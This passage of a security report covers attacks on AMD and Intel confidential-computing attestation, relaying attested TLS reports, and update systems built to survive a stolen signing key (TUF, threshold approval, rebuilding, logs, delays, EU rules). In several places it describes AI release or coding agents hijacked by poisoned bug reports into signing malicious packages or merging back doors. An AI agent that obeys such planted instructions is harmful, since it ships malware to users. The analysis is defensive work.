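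Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan processors, AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP. They began with the MilanLaunchy attack, which rolls the security processor back to old firmware to run the attacker's code on it. The flaw, which AMD disclosed in 2021, is in the chip's permanent start-up code, so AMD cannot remove it from existing processors and instead raised the firmware's version number. MilanLaunchy still worked on the old version, but the hash chain kept the attacker from obtaining newer keys.

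BadFuse defeats that remedy. The chip stores the root seed in fuses, tiny components that software can change only once. AMD blocked later software from reading these fuses but not from writing to them. Shen and Qin found two ways to recover the seed using write access.

The attack runs entirely in software, but the attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware and restart it. Earlier researchers had extracted such seeds by disturbing the processor's voltage, which normally meant opening the case. Each chip has its own seed, but one seed, which the attacker could extract from a second-hand server, is enough to fool a verifier that accepts any genuine Milan processor.

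In a reply dated 29 April 2026, which Shen and Qin reproduce, AMD said that an internal expert did not believe any action was necessary because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. BadFuse does depend on MilanLaunchy, but that is a poor reason to do nothing. AMD's earlier remedy left MilanLaunchy working and relied on the root seed staying secret, and BadFuse reveals the root seed.

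BadFuse has been shown only on Milan. AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors have an extra check on decrypted firmware that blocks MilanLaunchy. To use BadFuse on them, an attacker would need another way to run code on the security processor, and the fuses would need to have the same weakness.

Requiring newer firmware no longer helps with Milan, because a forged report can list any version. Shen and Qin's main remedies, such as write protection for the fuses, are changes to the chip's design. A company that releases keys based on AMD's reports can move its agents to newer processors and stop accepting reports from Milan. Or it could accept reports only from the Milan chips it has reason to trust.

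### TEE.fail: reading keys from the memory bus

The TEE.fail attack, from October 2025, requires physical access to the server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device that sits between a server's processor and a memory module and records the data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They spent under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

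The processor encrypts this data deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can't read the values directly but can recognise repeats. When a program makes a digital signature, it may look up numbers in a table, and which entries it looks up depends on the private key. By recognising the encrypted entries, the researchers worked out an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation. They also needed control of the operating system to put the right data on the memory module they were watching.

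The server had all of Intel's updates and the highest trust status. With the server's key, the researchers could sign reports for any software on any processor. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the attack took about 15 minutes, and a forged report with nonsensical measurements still passed at the highest trust level.

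Attestation of graphics processors failed as well. SecurityWeek notes that Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Once the researchers could forge that machine's report, they passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own and ran workloads without any protection. Anyone who hosted an agent's language model this way could read or change its prompts. The "signature valid" deception described earlier would then be possible even if the user had checked an attestation report for the graphics processor.

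On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys that OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, was using inside a confidential virtual machine. They did not extract an attestation key, but for a release agent this could be just as harmful. An attacker who obtains the company's release-signing key from a genuine protected machine can sign packages without forging an attestation report.

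Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, microcode (low-level code that a manufacturer can update) cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. When the attack became public, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside research. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a later physical attack, from September 2026, that discards writes to memory so the processor keeps using old data. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief access to the machine.

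| Attack | Access needed | Products | What the attacker gets | Does a patch help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Shown on AMD Zen 5; AMD lists fixes for EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | A false measurement with a genuine signature, or access to a protected machine's memory | Yes, if verifiers refuse older firmware |
| BadFuse | The same, plus the ability to install old firmware and restart | AMD EPYC Milan | The root seed, and so reports for any firmware version | No, and AMD considers no action necessary |
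| TEE.fail | The operating system and physical access to the running server | Intel's 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Intel attestation keys; on AMD, keys from inside a protected machine | No |

### Physical attacks and rented hardware

AMD and Intel both consider attacks like TEE.fail out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for that reason, and Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change the company's earlier position. But AMD did patch another physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considered that one out of scope too.

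For an agent on a rented server, the exclusion is mostly reasonable when the attacker is an outsider. Someone who hijacks a release agent through a bug report, or breaks into the hypervisor over the internet, cannot also get past the guards and biometric locks at a large cloud provider's data centre and attach a device to the right server.

It is less reasonable if the company wants protection from the provider itself. As Asad and colleagues observe, the company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the machine. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a malicious hypervisor, but not against the machine's owner. A provider that cannot read an agent's memory through the hypervisor might still read it with a $1,000 device. The risk is greatest with a small or unknown provider, which has less reputation to lose.

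The exclusion fails completely when the verifier does not know whose machine produced the report. Suppose a company runs its release agent in a well-guarded data centre. An attacker buys an Intel server, extracts its attestation key at home and forges a report with the agent's approved measurement. If the company's key service accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, it gives the attacker the release-signing key. The data centre's guards cannot prevent this because the attacker never needs physical access to the company's server.

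The service therefore needs to know which machines to accept. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of individual processors known to be in safe places. A company with three release servers could easily keep such a list, but a cloud service that moves virtual machines between thousands of servers would find it harder. Like the list of approved measurements, this list has to be kept where the agent can't change it.

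### Relaying a genuine report

An attacker can also relay a genuine report from another machine without breaking any chip. Binding the report to the connection is supposed to prevent this, but research published in 2026 showed that common ways of binding them are not enough.

The research concerns attested TLS. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, starts with a handshake in which the two sides agree on secret keys for encrypting the data. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, which several systems send during the handshake. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) used ProVerif, a program similar to the Tamarin Prover used to check Omega's protocol, to analyse seven ways of binding such a report to the connection, and found that none of them prevented relaying.

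Sardar (2026) illustrates the attack with a genuine AI agent as the machine that supplies the report. If the report is bound to the agent's temporary TLS key, the attack runs as follows:

1. A client, such as a key service, tries to connect to the agent but reaches the attacker.
2. The attacker obtains a genuine report from the agent's machine.
3. Using a stolen copy of the agent's temporary key, the attacker completes the handshake with the client.
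4. The client verifies the report and sends its secrets to the attacker.

The attack depends on the stolen key, which the official description of the flaw, reproduced in CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, also presents as a condition. An attacker might get the key through a software bug or by taking over an agent process that holds it (degree 2). Binding the report only to the client's nonce is weaker still, because the attacker can forward the nonce to the genuine agent without stealing anything.

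Van Lare (2026) explains the problem in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, written on behalf of Anjuna, a company that sells an alternative. The machine produces its report before the key that will encrypt the application's data exists, so the report cannot be bound to that key.

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake. The machine can then include a value E derived from the secret that the two sides share:

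report data = H(n || E).

In a relay, the client shares one secret with the attacker, and the attacker shares a different one with the genuine agent. The agent's report therefore contains a different E from the one the client expects, so the client rejects the report even if the attacker has a copy of the agent's temporary key.

The flaw affected Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, from version 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. One draft internet standard was withdrawn in July 2026. In September, the company Privasys switched to attestation after the handshake. That month, Sardar and colleagues still considered implementations from Edgeless Systems and Meta vulnerable.

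They also compare severity scores, 7.5 out of 10 for the attested TLS flaw and 5.9 for Fabricked, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is rough because it leaves out TEE.fail, which has no score but can produce a false report on a fully updated server. The TLS flaw is also much easier to repair, because developers can change the protocol without replacing processors.

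Developers can also have the client wait before sending data. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a client-side gate that lets the handshake begin but holds back all application data until the server proves that its contribution to the connection's keys came from inside the protected machine. A key service with such a gate would send a signing key only after verifying that proof.

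### Tying a report to a data centre

Binding a report to a connection proves which machine is at the other end, but not where it is. A forger with an extracted attestation key can also bind a false report to their own connection. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding evidence from the cloud provider that the machine is in its data centre.

Their design uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records what a machine loads at start-up and signs the record. The verifier receives two pieces of evidence:

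- The processor's attestation report, with a certificate from the chip's manufacturer
- The TPM's signed record, with a certificate from the cloud provider

The protected machine cross-links its report and its TPM record, and the verifier compares the measurements in both. This is meant to prevent an attacker from combining a report from one machine with a TPM record from another. A forger with the extracted Intel key would then also need matching evidence from a TPM that the provider had certified.

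Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype for Intel processors on Google Cloud and proved in a mathematical model that the protocol is secure even if the host's software is malicious. They don't yet support AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the measurements of running software that the comparison needs. The model assumes that the provider protects its servers from physical attack and certifies only its own TPMs. They justify these assumptions by arguing that a provider caught tampering would lose far more in reputation than it could gain.

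According to the Ritual employee's analysis, Google's reports for Intel-based confidential virtual machines carry no Google signature that shows where the machine is. Anyone could run Google's published firmware on a suitable server outside Google's cloud and get a report that looked the same. Microsoft's cloud supplies a certificate showing that a machine runs there, but customers cannot fully check the Microsoft software underneath. Only AWS can sign reports for Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so an extracted Intel or AMD key is useless to a forger, but the customer has to trust AWS completely.

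Intel has published a way for any hosting company to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, though the tools had not been released when the analysis appeared. *TEE Anchor* (2026) similarly proposes proving which organisation a machine belongs to. It argues that this would also counter relaying, because an attacker could not physically attack a machine held by a trustworthy organisation. That holds only if stealing the connection key requires a physical attack, and a bug in the agent's own software could leak the key however well the machine is guarded.

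Proof of location also makes customers depend more on the provider, even though confidential computing was supposed to spare them from having to trust it. The proof works well against a forger with a server at home, but it does little against a hostile provider with Milan processors, because the provider could extract a root seed through software alone and then issue a genuine certificate for the machine's location.

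## Update systems designed to survive a compromised signer

A company can protect its signing keys well and still lose control of one. An attacker might forge the attestation report that releases a key, copy the key from a build job, or get a hijacked agent to sign the wrong package. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for software update systems, is designed on the assumption that attackers will eventually gain control of a key. It spreads authority over several keys, so an attacker who gets one still cannot install malware on users' machines.

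### The trouble with a single signing key

Around August 2008, an intruder broke into a system that Red Hat, a Linux company, used to sign packages. The intruder used it to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other machines. Red Hat believed the key itself was safe, because nobody could extract it from its custom hardware without physical access. But users' machines accepted any package signed with that key, and Red Hat had no secure way to make them stop.

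*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010), the paper that introduced TUF, treats the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to having the key. By that standard, a key is compromised if a hijacked agent can request signatures from it at will, however well the hardware protects the key itself.

Samuel and colleagues identify three things an updater has to verify: the content of an update, whether it is the latest one, and whether its files belong together. An attacker who can fake the content can install malware. An attacker who can hide new versions can keep users on an old, vulnerable one, which they call a freeze attack. An attacker who can mix files from different dates might combine today's program with last year's vulnerable library, even though both have genuine signatures.

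### Root, targets, snapshot and timestamp

TUF has four main roles, each with its own signed file. (The 2010 paper calls the snapshot role "release".)

| Role | What its file contains | Attack it answers | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for every role, and how many must sign | Continued use of a stolen key | Offline, with several holders |
| Targets | Hashes and sizes of approved packages | Malicious or altered packages | Offline, with several holders |
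| Snapshot | Current version numbers of the targets files | Mixing files from different dates | Offline if possible |
| Timestamp | Hash of the latest snapshot file, valid only briefly | Hiding new updates | Online, usually one key |

An offline key is kept on a machine without a network connection, so somebody has to go to that machine to use it. The timestamp key has to be online because an automated job uses it frequently. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives this as one reason for separating the timestamp and snapshot files, which lets the project keep the snapshot key offline.

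The updater comes with the root public keys built in. In the 2010 design, it checks for an update as follows:

1. It downloads the timestamp file and reads the hash of the latest snapshot file.
2. If the snapshot has changed, it downloads the new one and checks the hash.
3. It downloads any root or targets file that has changed. If the root file is new, it starts again with the new keys.
4. It finds the package in the targets file, downloads it and checks its length and hash.

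The updater accepts a file m from a role with keys K and threshold t only if

|{k ∈ K : Verify(k, m, σₖ) succeeds}| ≥ t, now < expiry(m), and version(m) ≥ the last version seen.

The signature condition counts different keys, so two signatures from the same key count only once. An old file sent by an attacker fails the version condition even if its signature still verifies.

The expiry date limits how long an attacker can replay the current file and pretend that nothing has changed. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the timestamp file expire after perhaps a day or two, and the root file after up to several years. If the root file expired quickly, the holders of the root keys would have to use them more often, which would expose the keys to theft. Expiry also depends on the user's clock, so an attacker who can turn the clock back can make an expired file look current.

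### What an attacker can do with each key

Someone who steals only the timestamp key can hide new updates until the snapshot file expires. If it expires after seven days, users' machines will detect a problem within a week. A thief who also has the snapshot key can mix old files. To install malware, the thief needs the timestamp, snapshot and targets keys, or enough root keys to replace all the others.

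Automation weakens this protection. If an automated job signs a new snapshot whenever the targets file changes, a thief with enough targets keys can upload a malicious targets file, and the job will sign a snapshot for it. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that the targets role may then have almost full control over what users install.

The TUF specification forbids online keys for any role that users ultimately trust for the files they install. A release agent that runs all day and holds enough keys to approve packages by itself would break this rule. The same agent could safely hold the timestamp key, because an attacker who hijacked it could delay updates but not create them.

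A project can also limit a signer to certain packages. In a trial with PyPI, Samuel and colleagues created a separate role for each of more than 8,000 Python libraries, so a key stolen from one developer could not approve anyone else's library. The snapshot file grew to about 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed, close to the 446 KB that the existing installer downloaded on each run.

TUF could have stopped the unauthorised Cline release, because the intruder had an npm token but would also have needed the maintainers' targets keys. It could also have stopped the malicious TanStack packages if the maintainers had kept their targets keys out of the release job. In both cases, users' installers would have had to enforce TUF's rules. TUF is already used in Fuchsia, a Google operating system, as Fuchsia's *Software Update System* documents.

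But TUF does not examine the code. Samuel and colleagues assume that a project's internal processes are secure. If an agent adds a back door and the maintainers sign the resulting package, the package passes every TUF check.

### Two signatures out of three

Samuel and colleagues recommend threshold approval for the root and targets roles, even in small projects. Suppose three signers guard a release and any two can approve it. If an attacker compromises each signer independently with probability 0.05, the attacker gets two or more with probability

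3(0.05²)(0.95) + 0.05³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725.

The larger term is the probability that exactly two signers are compromised, and the smaller term is the probability that all three are. The rule cuts the risk from 5% to about 0.7%. The 5% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why thresholds are attractive.

It no longer holds if the signers can fail together. As with Intune's approvers, three agents may share a host or read the same poisoned bug report. They may also be copies of one model, and so likely to follow the same hidden instruction. Samuel and colleagues make the same point about storage, noting that keys kept together are only as secure as a single key.

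To see how much this matters, let s be the probability of a shared event that compromises all three signers, and r the probability that a signer falls separately when no such event occurs. Each signer's total risk stays at 5% if

s + (1 − s)r = 0.05.

The 2-of-3 rule then fails with probability

s + (1 − s)[3r²(1 − r) + r³].

| Probability of a shared event, s | Risk with any two signatures | Risk with all three signatures |
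|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.73% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.47% | 1.01% |
| 2% | 2.27% | 2.00% |
| 5% | 5.00% | 5.00% |

A shared event with a 1% probability doubles the risk under the 2-of-3 rule. Requiring all three signatures then hardly helps, because the total risk can't fall below the probability of the shared event. That requirement also lets one lost key block every release. If the shared event has a 5% probability, the two extra signers add no protection.

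Running the agents on different hosts and models makes shared failures less likely, but they may still be reviewing material the attacker wrote. A better group of signers would fail in different ways. One could be a maintainer who reads the code, and another could be an ordinary program that rebuilds the package and compares hashes, since hidden instructions can't influence a hash comparison.

The power to replace signers also needs protection. Anyone who can add two keys to the approved list can satisfy the rule alone, much as a Global Administrator can get around Intune's Multi Admin Approval.

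### The Bybit theft: several people, one false screen

Human signers can also share a weakness. On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether, a cryptocurrency, from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit had kept the ether in a wallet that required several signers, and the signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a website run by Safe, the wallet's supplier.

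The attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and changed the code that the website sent to Bybit. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets. But the transaction they signed replaced the code that controlled the wallet, which let the attackers empty it without the signers' private keys.

The signatures were genuine, and the threshold rule worked as designed. Adding more approvers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same altered website, which is the shared event in the calculation above.

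The remedy is to use a device that the attacker doesn't control to show each signer what they are signing. If the website displays m but sends m′ for signature, the signing device should decode m′ itself and show the result on its own screen. The result has to be something a person can understand, because a 64-character hash alone is of little use to a signer who doesn't know what the hash should be.

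For a software release, the device could display the package's name, version and hash. Each maintainer would compare the hash with one from their own build, made on a different computer. For a policy change, the device could display a description such as "exclude this folder from antivirus scanning on 20,000 laptops". The approvers should not all use the same program to decode the change, or one flaw could mislead them all.

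### Rebuilding the package independently

An independent rebuilder takes the published source code, builds the package on its own machines and compares the result with the official one. If builds are reproducible, meaning the same source always gives the same bytes, any difference is a warning. SLSA explains that a poisoned cache in the original pipeline doesn't affect a rebuilder, because the rebuilder doesn't share that pipeline.

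Rebuilding prevents a bad update only if installers wait for the result. An installer could require that two independent rebuilders have obtained the same hash. Results published after users have installed the package only reveal the problem. SLSA also describes a simpler arrangement in which users download packages directly from a rebuilder they trust. This protects them if the original pipeline is compromised, even if no one compares hashes, but it makes them depend on the rebuilder.

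This check would have worked against the malicious agent-framework packages, because the harmful code was not in Microsoft's source repository. It fails if the back door is in the source, since every honest rebuilder will reproduce it. Rebuilding therefore won't catch a malicious change that a hijacked coding agent gets merged. Rebuilders can also all miss malicious code if they download the same compromised dependency.

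### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list where anyone can add entries but nobody can remove them without detection. The log's operator regularly signs a hash that covers the whole list. Anyone who has kept an earlier hash can ask for proof that the current list still contains every entry the earlier hash covered.

Logs mainly reveal bad updates. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a log stops an operator from secretly deploying a malicious build, but does not guarantee that anybody inspected the build. An installer can refuse any package that isn't in the log. An attacker can then still publish a malicious package, but has to record it in the log, where others can see it.

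A mandatory log of releases is most useful against attacks on selected victims. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, cites an attack on the updater of Notepad++, a text editor, that sent selected users to the attackers' server. With such a log, those users' machines would have rejected an unlisted version. If the attackers had listed it, the developers could have spotted a release they never made, as long as someone was watching the log. A log is less help against a hijacked agent that publishes through the usual account, because the new entry looks like any other release.

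### Waiting before installing

Delaying installation gives other people time to find a problem with an update. It protects a user if the delay is longer than the time between a bad update's publication and its removal. A one-day delay, the default in pnpm, would have been long enough to keep out Cline 2.3.0 and the two malicious agent-framework versions.

The delay helps only if someone examines new packages immediately, as security companies' scanners do. Even then, a short delay doesn't help against a well-hidden back door like the one in SolarWinds' updates, which customers ran for months before anyone noticed.

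A company could apply the same idea to its own device management. Before running any command to wipe more than 50 devices, Intune could alert several administrators and wait an hour, during which any of them could cancel the command. This would work only if no single hijacked account could shorten the wait or silence the alert.

### Urgent fixes and wider permissions

Delaying updates also delays security fixes. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that attackers may need only a few days, or even minutes, to exploit a flaw once it is public. It also reports that 45% of the IT service management providers in an ENISA survey took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

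On 11 and 12 October 2026, attackers raised the temperature in refrigerators and freezers at hundreds of French supermarkets, and many stores had to throw away all their fresh food (The Korea Times, *After fridge hacks, home appliances could be next, warns EU cyber chief*, 2026). The attackers exploited flaws in older software that nobody had updated, according to cna.gr's *Μετά τα ψυγεία, στο στόχαστρο των χάκερ και οι οικιακές συσκευές*.

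Both examples are stronger arguments against leaving software unpatched for months than against waiting a day. But a day can be too long for an internet-facing server when attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

Eurasia Review suggests treating routine fixes differently from changes that expand what a program may do. Let P(v) be the set of permissions that version v needs, such as which files it can read and which addresses it can contact. The customer's system installs the new version automatically if

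P(new) ⊆ P(old),

and otherwise asks the customer to approve the additional permissions. The operating system or a network filter should enforce the limits, because a malicious update could switch off any check inside the program itself.

The article gives the example of an accountant whose backup program starts copying clients' tax returns to a second location after a correctly signed update. If the accountant's system lets the program contact only the original location, the update can install but the second copy fails. The same limit would help against the malicious payroll-lib release described earlier, because a payroll program allowed to contact only the bank and the tax office cannot send passwords to a stranger's server.

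The limit is much weaker for programs that need broad access. Cline has to run commands and use the internet, so a malicious version could do a lot of harm without needing new permissions. Samuel and colleagues recommend giving updates no more privilege than they need and preventing them from modifying the updater, so that a later update can still repair the machine if a bad one gets through.

A release also shouldn't skip the waiting period just because its publisher calls it an urgent security fix, since a hijacked release agent could use the same label. A fix that asks for no new permissions could skip the wait but still need two maintainers' signatures and a matching rebuild. Those checks might take minutes or hours, depending on how quickly the maintainers respond.

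Another way to limit the damage is to install an update on a few machines first. Greece's National Cybersecurity Authority recommends this, along with testing and a plan for restoring the previous version. According to debater.gr's *Εθνική Αρχή Κυβερνοασφάλειας*, the authority argues that organizations should handle risky updates by planning better rather than delaying them. Staged installation catches crashes well because they are obvious, but it would probably miss a back door that waits two weeks before doing anything.

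### What the European Union asks for

The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024), adopted in October 2024, sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Annex I requires manufacturers to be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates. Where applicable, products must install these automatically by default, within an appropriate time. Users must be able to opt out easily and to postpone an update temporarily. According to a recital, which explains the law's purpose, users should also be able to approve the installation as a final step.

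The Act therefore encourages fast installation but allows a short delay. It also requires manufacturers to distribute updates securely and, where technically feasible, to deliver security fixes separately from new features. This makes it easier to install routine fixes while holding back changes that expand a program's permissions.

The main obligations of the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, according to ENISA's *Product Security* page. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and then a final report. This reporting alerts the authorities to a malicious update but doesn't stop it. The rules also cover manufacturers outside the EU that sell there, but generally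 not standalone cloud services.

ENISA published its advisory on secure updates on 4 November 2026, according to Eurasia Review. The consultation draft from May, which may differ in detail from the final text, offers guidance mainly for small and medium-sized manufacturers. It covers configuration and policy updates as well as software. Its recommendations include:

- Sign the description of each update, including the package's hash, and protect the signing keys, for example in dedicated hardware.
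- Give keys separate roles, and replace them promptly if someone may have stolen them.
- Reject expired descriptions and old versions, even if their signatures are valid.
- Treat download servers as untrusted, so that breaking into one is not enough to distribute malware.
- Require separate people to prepare and approve high-impact releases.

The draft suggests threshold signatures, signed provenance and frameworks such as TUF for products that need more protection. These suggestions are not binding, and ENISA states that following the advisory does not create a presumption that a product complies with the Act.

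The draft's worked example, an internet-connected thermostat, uses a simpler design. An offline root key authorises one operational key, which signs every routine update. If an attacker steals the operational key, the manufacturer can replace it without changing the root key in each thermostat. Until then, the attacker can sign malicious firmware that every thermostat will accept, and so can a hijacked agent with access to that key. The draft mentions AI as a reason to expect more vulnerabilities and more patches, but includes no advice on whether an AI agent should hold a signing key or count as one of the approvers.
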